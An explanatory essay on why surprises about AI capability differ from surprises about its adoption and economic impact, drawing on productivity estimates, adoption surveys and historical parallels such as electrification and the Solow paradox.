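# Confusing surprises about AI capability with surprises about adoption and economic impact

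## What separates a surprise about capability from one about adoption or economic impact?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can defy expectations in what it can do, how much people use it, or how it affects an economy. Arguments about whether AI has run ahead of expectations or fallen behind them often shift between these, which is why two facts from late 2026 sound contradictory. In September, about 10,000 AI agents (programs that work through long tasks on their own) directed by OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Yet AI's effect on the growth of aggregate productivity, roughly how much an economy produces from its workers and equipment, has been "small so far", according to Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial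 Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*.

Carollo and colleagues, economists at the US Federal Reserve, include both facts in their paper, citing the Navier-Stokes result in a footnote as an example of AI speeding up research. They rightly see no conflict between the two. A handful of experts can confirm a proof even if nobody else uses the model that found it, while aggregate productivity changes only when many people work differently.

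### Three things to be surprised about

Here, a surprise is a gap between a dated expectation and the outcome. It is upward if the outcome exceeded the expectation and downward if it fell short.

Capability means what a model can do when competently prompted, equipped with tools and given enough computing time, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, though a single feat can also serve as evidence. Testing is quick. Developers can run a benchmark before they release a model, and when a proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out on 20 November 2026, volunteers certified it the next day in the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits that proof to Claude, a model from Anthropic. Elicitation, the work of getting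 a model to show its full ability, can take longer, so a low score may reflect a poor test rather than a weak model.

Benchmarks also make expectations unusually clear, because a forecaster can name a score and a date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives several examples, including a forecast that put most of its probability on a score between 5 and 20 per cent by June 2022. But a surprise on one benchmark may not extend to other abilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a possible future in which AI solves long-standing mathematical puzzles while progress in messier domains remains slow.

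Adoption is how many people and firms use AI, how often and how deeply. Researchers measure it mostly with surveys, whose results arrive some months after the behaviour they describe. Estimates vary widely depending on the survey. TechInformed reported on a Federal Reserve note that compared three American surveys of adoption around the end of 2025. About 18 per cent of firms had adopted AI, about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. A 2023 forecast that adoption would reach 50 per cent by then would have been far too high by the figure for firms and far too low by the figure for the labour force.

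Counting users also doesn't show how deeply AI is integrated into work. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 per cent of occupations, but at least half do in only 40 per cent. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), people who expect AI to transform the economy slowly think we should watch its integration into the economy, and that app sign-ups are a misleading guide to this.

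Economic impact is the measured change that AI causes in output, productivity, employment, wages or prices. The data come from the national accounts, in which statistical agencies record a country's output and spending, and from labour-market statistics. Productivity can mean either labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, or total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that neither more labour nor more capital explains. A firm that buys each employee a second computer may raise its labour productivity without changing its total factor productivity. The two can diverge for years. Fortune (2026) described such a divergence in the United States, with solid gains in labour productivity but little growth in total factor productivity.

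The word "causes" makes that definition hard to apply. American labour productivity has run above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, which looks like an upward surprise, but Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that AI adoption explains little of the shift. AI can also affect the economy without changing productivity. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that data-centre construction and the accompanying stock-market boom had together raised US output by about 0.6 per cent. This increase comes from extra demand, through spending on construction and by shareholders who feel richer, and would exist even if the finished data centres had not yet raised productivity.

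Economic impact can take years to appear in the statistics. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* quotes the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Labour productivity began to accelerate nine years later, around mid-1996. Asking managers is quicker but less reliable. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms, who perceived larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure.

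### The chain from model to output

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have given the most widely read account of how these three things connect. They published an essay in 2025 and restated its thesis in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, where they write of a "long causal chain" between gains in capability and effects on society. They divide the chain into four stages. Legal work makes a convenient example:

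1. Invention: a developer trains a more capable language model.
2. Innovation: a company builds a legal research tool on top of it.
3. Early adoption: some lawyers start using the tool and learn what it is good for.
4. Adaptation: law firms change how they staff and bill their cases, and courts and regulators change their rules to suit.

Early adoption and adaptation together make up diffusion, in which use of the technology spreads through an economy and firms reorganise work around it. The effect on measured output comes last, once enough firms have adapted. In the slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses a different measure for each stage: benchmarks for models, "uplift studies" for products (experiments that compare people working with and without a tool), surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for adaptation. A capability surprise therefore concerns invention,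 an adoption surprise concerns the two stages of diffusion, and a surprise about economic impact concerns the measured output that follows.

Each link depends on things that the link before it does not determine. Economists sometimes build this into their models. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), capability grows at a constant exponential rate, while the share of automatable tasks that firms have actually automated follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which in its standard form is

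d(t) = D / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here D is the long-run ceiling on adoption, k is the speed of diffusion and t₀ is the time when adoption rises fastest. The growth rate of capability does not appear in the formula, so someone who learns that models have improved twice as fast as expected learns nothing about D, k or t₀. Those depend on things like liability, quality checks and the cost of fitting AI into existing systems.

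Capability, adoption and economic impact are surely not completely independent. A much better model can give firms a reason to adopt AI faster. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, suggests two ways this might happen: AI might adapt itself to a job, so that nobody has to redesign the job around it, or a few bold early adopters might out-compete everyone else and force them to catch up. Use also affects capability, more in some fields than in others. AlphaZero, a chess program, needed three hours of play against itself to surpass every human player, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars have improved over two decades largely through trials on real roads. The strength of these links therefore has to be found out case by case.

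Widespread adoption of AI can produce only a small gain in productivity. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* lists the quantities that matter: how widely people adopt the technology, how intensively they use it, and how much it improves output on each task. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan's slides put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies an assumed gain of about a quarter on each assisted hour. If the survey had found 60 per cent of adults using AI, but the extra people opened a chatbot only once a month, measured adoption would have been much higher and the productivity estimate almost the same.

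### Six surprises

Surprises of either sign have occurred at every point.

| | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Experts in 2021 greatly underestimated how fast scores would rise on MATH and MMLU, two hard benchmarks, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* recounts. | OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025 who had expected a leap. |
| Adoption | ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, among the fastest starts of any software. | Almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on a given day. |
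| Economic impact | Analysts keep raising their forecasts of spending on data centres, which Furman puts at about $840 billion a year. | Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists; projections have the profession growing for decades. |

Some of these examples rest on firmer expectations than others. The 2021 forecasters wrote down numbers and dates. Nobody in particular had forecast ChatGPT's first two months, so the "expectation" there is only the record of earlier apps, and the AI as Normal Technology guide objects to that comparison. Some of those apps were social networks, which are of little use until a user's friends have joined, and one was invitation-only at first. Two months is also too short for anyone to have changed how they work. The low use of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, did surprise particular people, Narayanan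 and Kapoor, who found the figure hard to grasp even though it supported their case.

Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made two forecasts at once. He predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, which is a claim about capability. His advice to stop training radiologists implied a forecast about employment, which holds only if hospitals replace radiologists once software can match them. Narayanan notes that the profession's expected growth does not seem to depend on any identified ability in which radiologists still beat AI. If that is right, the employment forecast failed for reasons that had little to do with what the software can do.

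The claim that "AI has disappointed" is incomplete unless it specifies a stage (such as capability or adoption), a date, and whose expectation the outcome missed. GPT-5's capability, for example, fell short of the hype of mid-2025 but was well ahead of what experts had forecast in 2021. Its effect on adoption was positive, since it dramatically increased the use of thinking models by choosing automatically when to "think". Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled when readers became more receptive to their thesis after the release. They had predicted slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so a weak model didn't support their thesis, just as a breakthrough the next day wouldn't have undermined it.

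A forecaster can also be right about one stage and wrong about another, and so be surprised by only one of them. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, published predictions under the title "What 2026 looks like". Narayanan and Kapoor judge the technical predictions "eerily accurate" but those about social effects mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

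### Why the stage matters for safety

A dangerous capability is an ability, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon, that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or a model used it without human approval. Whether a developer or a government would know that a model had acquired one is a question about invention. But much of the public argument over how seriously to take AI draws on evidence about economic impact, such as productivity figures, employment and returns on investment.

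That evidence can miss the relevant models. The model that solved the Navier-Stokes problem was not available to the public. It had no customers, so no household or business survey that month could have detected customer use, and it contributed almost nothing to measured output. The same would have been true if its unusual ability had been breaking into computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise when people deploy it, but they do not base their case for safety on slow economic effects. They describe their economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so a reader can coherently accept one and reject the other. They also want better measurements of capability, and plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early-warning system that would detect when agents cross capability thresholds for large real-world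 effects. They think crossing such a threshold is necessary for those effects but not always sufficient.

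## How can a capable technology leave productivity almost unchanged?

A better model raises productivity only in the hours when people use it, and most people use AI for a small part of their working week. A rough formula for the gain in labour productivity is:

gain ≈ share of workers using AI × share of their hours spent using it × time saved in those hours

Suppose that 40 per cent of workers use AI for 10 per cent of their hours, and that it saves them a quarter of that time. The economy then saves 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 1 per cent of its working time. Spread over three years, that adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is small enough to go unnoticed among the usual fluctuations in the data.

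Now suppose a new model doubles the time saved, from a quarter to a half. The total saving rises to only 2 per cent. Even a model that did the work instantly would save only 4 per cent, because people use AI in 4 per cent of all working hours. A larger saving would require more people to use AI, or the same people to use it for more of their work. A better model may well persuade them to do so, but they would still have to change their habits.

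The formula also assumes that people use the time they save to do more work. If an employee finishes a report an hour early and spends the hour reading the news, the firm produces no more than before.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect uses similar arithmetic. It comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), who first circulated it in 2024. Acemoglu relied on Hulten's theorem, under which a cheaper way of doing a task raises total factor productivity by roughly the cost saving multiplied by the task's share of the economy. This gives:

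productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimated from earlier research that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, and that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of those. On the tasks where firms used it, AI would cut labour costs by about 27 per cent, and labour made up a little over half of the total cost. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over ten years. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53 per cent because early experiments had tested AI on tasks that are unusually easy to learn.

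Some of these inputs now look dated. The 27 per cent is the average of two results from early chatbots, a 14 per cent gain among customer-support agents and a 40 per cent cut in the time people needed for professional writing. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) describes both. The 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, which is a poor guide to what language models cost to use.

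Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use newer numbers in the same kind of formula. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, and they attach no probabilities to their scenarios. For mid-2026 they estimate that AI affects 14 per cent of the economy's tasks and that people use it about 10 per cent of the time they do those tasks. With the savings they assume, this gives a productivity gain of 0.25 to 0.4 per cent since 2024. That gain, over about two years, is roughly half of Acemoglu's ten-year total, but it would still be hard to see in national statistics.

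| | Tasks AI affects | Share of those done with AI | Cost saving when used | Productivity gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, ten years | 20% | 23% | 27% (labour costs) | 0.66% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest, 2030 | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial, 2030 | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, 2030 | 50% | 60% | 55% | 14% |

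The modest scenario reaches almost the same figure as Acemoglu's estimate, but about four years sooner. From the modest scenario to the extreme one, the saving on each task roughly doubles, while the share of all work done with AI rises from 4 to 30 per cent. Most of the difference between the two scenarios therefore comes from how widely people use AI.

In these scenarios, gross domestic product (GDP) rises by more than total factor productivity. GDP is the value of everything a country produces for sale or through its government, and in the substantial scenario it is 8.3 per cent higher than it would have been without AI. It rises by more because, when AI takes over a task, capital does the work that labour did before, and firms build more capital to do it.

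Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same basic method as Acemoglu in 2024 but questioned some of his inputs. They calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, while he had calculated less than 0.1, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Because the same formula can produce estimates more than sevenfold apart, any single estimate of this kind is probably best treated as an illustration.

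### Bottlenecks

These formulas add up savings on separate tasks, but most work needs several tasks done together. Imagine a surveyor who spends four days a week writing reports and one day inspecting houses. If AI made the reports ten times faster to write, the surveyor's output would rise to 3.6 times its original level. If AI made them instant, the surveyor could inspect houses all week, and output would reach five times its original level. That second gain is smaller than the first, and output can't rise any further however good the AI gets at reports.

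The fivefold increase is also the best case, because it assumes that the surveyor can find five times as many houses to inspect and that everyone else involved in a sale can keep up. If every sale also needs a solicitor and the solicitors are already busy, the extra reports wait until a solicitor is free.

Economists call such tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had gone brittle in the cold. The post also summarises work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American income per person kept growing at about 2 per cent a year over that period.

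How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, written σ, which measures how easily plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI provides an unlimited amount of the tasks that account for a share s of spending, while the output of every other task stays fixed. If σ is below one, total output is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Jones calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, or about half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 per cent. This assumes that s is 0.5 and σ is 0.2. With σ at 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues, including Jones, use, the same change would double GDP. Published estimates of σ range from below one to above one, so the 19 per cent figure depends heavily on a poorly known parameter.

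Much of the disagreement about explosive growth is over how far the tasks that still need humans limit output. In the simulations behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is about 0.6, and growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Full automation would remove the human bottleneck. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, even without better production methods.

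Past automation gives some support to the weak-links view. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but their machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines helped mostly by taking over more kinds of work. But the figure is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to work out when businesses automated each task, a step they call "heroic".

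The weak links that slow productivity growth may not slow AI's harms. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may even speed up the risks, since damage to one link can do great harm. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system while most other work remained unautomated.

### What double-digit growth would require

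Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI could push economic growth to 10 to 15 per cent a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) think this is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they are very optimistic about the technology and believe an explosion in capabilities is already happening.

They list five assumptions that must all hold:

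1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending a lot on the things that AI has automated.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents driven by AI don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, so that technology itself improves explosively.

When something becomes very cheap, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it, and further improvements then add little to GDP. Software is only about 2 per cent of the American economy, so making it free would not make the country vastly richer. Spending shifts towards whatever is still expensive, such as land, scarce materials or the company of other people. This idea goes back to the economist William Baumol. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* applied it to AI and found that growth could remain steady even with nearly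 complete automation.

The third assumption matters because workers are also customers. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent a year while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. But their model leaves out any fall in demand when people lose their jobs, so it relies on this assumption without testing it.

The same scenario casts some doubt on whether the fifth assumption is necessary. Growth reaches double digits even though faster research adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030. Automating existing work quickly enough can apparently produce a burst of growth without an explosion in research, though it might not sustain that growth for decades.

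Moll and Imas recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years has grown by 4.7 per cent a year, while one that becomes ten times as large in that time has grown by 16.6 per cent a year. They consider 4 to 5 per cent a reasonable baseline, which would be more than twice the American average since 1870. They would call that growth massive, though it would disappoint somebody who expected 15 per cent.

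### The cost of checking

Time spent checking AI's work reduces the time it saves. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, calls this the "verification tax" and thinks earlier digital tools largely avoided it. A spreadsheet might pass on a bad number someone had typed in, and a search engine might return an irrelevant source, but neither made up calculations or sources. AI produces work that looks finished but can be wrong in plausible ways, so a person who is accountable for the result has to check it, and often needs the same expertise the AI was supposed to replace.

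In 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court with citations that AI had made up. Opposing counsel found the errors before the firm did.

Checking AI's output can use up much of the time it saves. Hazan cites a 2026 study by Workday, a business software company, in which reviewing and correcting that output took up 37 to 40 per cent of the time AI had apparently saved. If the 25 per cent saving in the first example doesn't account for checking, losing 40 per cent of it would leave a saving of 15 per cent, and the economy-wide gain would fall from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

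Frey argues that the amount of work needed to check and correct AI output depends on the task. Customer-support work is fairly standard and easy to evaluate, which helps explain why an AI assistant raised productivity there by 14 per cent. In a trial from early 2025, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 per cent longer with AI, partly because they had to review and correct its code. Those tools are now old, and a more reliable model should need less correction.

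Some checking can be automated. A computer can verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so nobody has to go through it line by line. No similar check exists for a legal strategy or a diagnosis. Frey's bottleneck therefore seems real but varies by field, and it's probably worst in professions where mistakes are serious and take a long time to show up.

### Why the gains can arrive late

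Firms may have to reorganise before a new technology does much for them. The classic example is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David studied in a 1990 paper on why computers had not yet raised productivity. The light bulb dates from 1879, but some twenty years later only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories, according to David's figures in Faster, Please's *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT*.

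Factories that switched from steam to electricity often saw little gain in productivity at first, according to History News Network. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a system of shafts, and the machines that needed the most power had to stand close to it. Owners initially replaced the steam engine with an electric one and left everything else as it was. Eventually firms worked out that they could give each worker a small motor and lay out the machines on a single floor, in the order the product moved. This gave workers more decisions to make, so firms also had to change their training and contracts.

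The productivity gains came around 40 years after the technology. David and Wright found in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly after the First World War, as firms adopted this new kind of factory.

Computers also took a long time to show up in the productivity statistics. Economists call this the Solow paradox, after a remark by Robert Solow in the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987 (Reed College, *Case of the Day*). *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviewed the usual explanations. One was that computers made up a small share of GDP and of the country's capital, so even large improvements in them could not raise total productivity much. Hazan dates the surge to 1995–2005, when productivity growth rose from 1.4 to 2.7 per cent a year.

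Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that measured productivity might even fall before it rises, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. As Hazan explains, firms invest in things like new procedures, staff training and better data, and the statistics include the cost of this work but leave out most of the value of what it creates.

If a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a week, and it moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI, output falls to 95 units. Hours stay the same, so measured labour productivity drops by 5 per cent. If the redesign later allows the firm to produce 115 units, measured productivity jumps. The statistics understate productivity in the first period because they leave out the value of the redesign, and overstate it in the second because they leave out the investment that made the extra output possible.

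Output would also have dropped to 95 units if the five employees had been wasting their time. The dip alone therefore doesn't show whether the investment was useful, and a sceptic can fairly suspect that "delay" is an excuse. Firms that reorganised early would provide better evidence. If the J-curve explains the weak figures, their productivity should start to exceed that of similar firms that bought the same AI and changed nothing else.

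### What GDP misses

Some benefits would not appear in GDP even after every firm had reorganised, because GDP mostly counts things that people pay for. Someone who uses a free chatbot to write a complaint to a landlord, instead of paying a lawyer, is better off, but GDP falls by the lawyer's fee. Korinek and colleagues assign no value to home use of AI, since it lies largely outside GDP.

Health could be a bigger omission. Conversable Economist suggests that if AI helped researchers make faster progress on cancer, heart disease or Alzheimer's, the extra years of healthy life might matter more to people than any effect on growth. GDP would include spending on the treatments but not the value of the extra years.

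Because of these gaps, AI could have a small effect on GDP and a larger effect on people's lives. But the gaps aren't a reason to dismiss weak productivity figures, because if AI were greatly increasing what firms sell, most of that increase would appear in GDP.

### Is AI like electricity?

AI has some clear advantages over electricity. In 1900, a factory owner who wanted electric power needed wiring and motors, plus a new building to get the full benefit. Most office workers can use AI on computers they already have. The expensive equipment is in data centres, and Korinek and colleagues note that investors around the world can finance these and build them in a year or two. AI might also help reorganise the work around it.

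Frey expects AI's potential to remain limited until regulation, professional standards, insurance and the courts catch up. Releasing a new model every few months does little to speed up these changes. Physical work also limits AI's effect on productivity. About 38 per cent of American workers are in jobs such as construction, cleaning and transport, which Korinek and colleagues assume AI will not directly affect before 2030. Rapid progress in robotics would make that assumption too cautious.

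The comparison with electricity also has a selection problem. People choose electricity and computers as precedents because both eventually raised productivity, but a technology that never did would have looked much the same in its first decade. The precedents give reason to expect that gains can arrive after a long delay, but less reason to expect that they will be large. The productivity surge from computers lasted only about ten years, and the long-run American growth rate stayed near 2 per cent through the arrival of electricity, cars, antibiotics and the internet.

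In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, growth speeds up slightly if AI continues this pattern, to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI breaks with the pattern and the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, with incomes heading towards infinity around 2060. Even then, the explosion comes only once machines have taken over the last weak links, so growth figures would show little sign of it for many years beforehand.

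## How far has AI spread, and what has it done to productivity so far?

In August 2025 more than half of Americans reported using AI. A year later only about a fifth of American firms used it in a given fortnight, and labour productivity was growing about as fast as it had on average since 2019. The Federal Reserve paper by Carollo and colleagues, published on 12 November 2026, is the fullest recent account of how these facts relate. They find that adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They also find that the effects on jobs and productivity are small, though they expect large and lasting effects on productivity eventually. They finished most of the analysis in June, so it leaves out the second half of 2026.

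### Who uses AI

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American employers whether they have used AI in the past fortnight. Between December 2025 and early May 2026 the share that said yes stayed between 17 and 20 per cent, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reported that it averaged just over 21 per cent in the second quarter. In the August 2026 figures charted in *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, about a fifth of the smallest firms used AI, compared with more than a third of the largest.

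These numbers are hard to compare with older ones. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any business function". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job adverts could have answered no in October and yes in December without changing how it used AI. Adoption was already rising quickly from a low base under the old wording, growing by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

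The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. In the third quarter of 2023 their answers implied that the share of users would grow by over 25 per cent in that time, but it grew by 14 per cent. By 2025 firms' forecasts were more accurate, and recent adoption has hardly surprised them. At the start of that year about 9 per cent planned to be using AI by the summer, and a Federal Reserve (2026) note found that adoption at the end of June matched those plans. At the end of 2025 just over 20 per cent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent did.

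Other counts are much higher. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) gives a figure for the whole population from the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of individuals. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives one for businesses that pay for AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Census Bureau researchers, weights firms by number of employees. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of senior executives.

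| Group | Share using AI | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | just over 21% | April–June 2026 | TechInformed |
| US firms, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025–January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers, using generative AI for work | about 41% | November 2025 | Allen |
| People in the US, any use | 55% | August 2025 | Wells |
| US businesses that pay for AI | more than half | September 2026 | St. Louis Fed |
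| US firms, according to their executives | 78% | November 2025–January 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |

The figure for businesses that pay seems to come from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers may not be typical firms. The executives' figure is harder to explain. It appears to weight firms by employment, so the closest Census figure is 32 per cent, still less than half as high. Part of the difference probably comes from what counts as use. An executive answering for a whole company may count a pilot project in one department, while a firm that last used AI a month ago should answer no to the Census Bureau.

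### How much they use it

*Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, has the best international evidence on how deeply firms use AI. According to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, teams at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Australia's Macquarie University asked nearly 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Across the four countries, 69 per cent of firms used AI.

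More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

That result is less bad for AI than it sounds. The three years began around the time of ChatGPT's release, and for much of that time firms had only chatbots to work with. The average gain can also be respectable when most firms report none. If nine firms in ten gain nothing and the tenth becomes 10 per cent more productive, the average gain is 1 per cent. Furman described roughly this distribution to the Chinese journalist 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), saying that perhaps 10 per cent of firms have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it. Most firms haven't used it on a large scale. A third group has become less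 productive for now, as the J-curve would predict.

The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, while cutting employment by 0.7 per cent. Employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 per cent. The productivity gain executives predicted is less than half a percentage point a year, so they aren't forecasting an economic explosion, even though Yotzov and colleagues call the predicted effects "sizable".

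In a survey of American executives, Baslandze and colleagues also found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and the gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and extra demand rather than from cutting costs. In a survey of workers, the St. Louis Fed found that people doing very similar work differ a lot in whether they use generative AI, so adoption probably depends on more than how useful the technology is for a task.

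### Pay, hours and jobs

Surveys of executives depend on what executives notice. Danish administrative records of each worker's earnings and hours allow a stricter test. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked these records to surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, conducted in late 2023 and 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, such as software development, accountancy and journalism.

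Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers didn't, looking at how earnings and hours changed in each group after ChatGPT's launch. Simply comparing chatbot users with everyone else would be misleading, because early users may have been ambitious people whose pay was going to rise anyway. If chatbots had raised pay, earnings should have grown more at the firms that encouraged their use.

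Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of AI on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations they studied, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

This is strong evidence about pay and hours but weaker evidence about productivity, though people often cite it for the latter. ITPro, for example, seems to mean this study when it mentions a Danish one that "found little impact on productivity". But the workers reported saving about 3 per cent of their time on average. Pay and hours would not change if employers kept that entire gain or workers spent the time on other tasks. The last survey also took place in late 2024, before most people had access to agents that could work alone for hours, so a repeat in 2026 might well find something different.

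American evidence is a little more mixed. Carollo and colleagues report some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but small effects on the labour market overall. They think most of the transition is still ahead.

### The productivity figures

American output per hour outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Bureau's release on 5 November also gave a figure of 3.6 per cent, which Newsroom America used in its headline, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The higher figure is the growth since the previous quarter, expressed as an annual rate. Output per hour rose by about 0.9 per cent in three months, which would come to 3.6 per cent over a year at the same pace.

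Quarterly productivity growth varies widely, and the revised rate for the third quarter of 2025 was 5.2 per cent. Growth over a full year is a better guide, and in the latest year it was 2.1 per cent. That is close to the average of 2.2 per cent a year that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported earlier in 2026 for the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019. Firms had much better AI models in the latest year than in 2021, but productivity grew no faster than the average for the cycle.

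Productivity has still grown faster since 2019 than in the years before the pandemic, but Carollo and colleagues find that most of the pickup came before generative AI had spread. Something else must therefore have started it, although people who think AI is already transforming the economy cite it as evidence. Çakır Melek and Miller similarly find that AI adoption explains little of the recent shift.

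The economist Alex Imas reads the data more hopefully. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review he updates as new studies appear, he originally wrote that the gains found in small studies had not reached the national statistics. He changed his mind in March 2026, after a large upward revision to productivity, and wrote that the statistics were showing signs of gains from AI. This was probably the revision in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics left output unchanged but lowered its estimate of hours worked from the spring of 2024 onwards. Fewer hours for the same output could mean that AI was saving people time, or that firms had become cautious about hiring and pushed their existing staff harder.

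Economists try to separate these explanations by adjusting for utilisation, which means how intensively firms use the workers and equipment they already have. A restaurant with the same waiters and ovens serves more meals on a busy night than on a quiet one. Its productivity rises, but nobody has invented anything. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a quarterly measure of total factor productivity that tries to remove this effect:

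adjusted productivity growth = output growth − growth due to more labour and capital − change in utilisation

The bank's economists cannot observe utilisation directly, so they infer it partly from hours per worker, which tend to rise when firms are busy. The estimate is therefore rough, especially for a single quarter.

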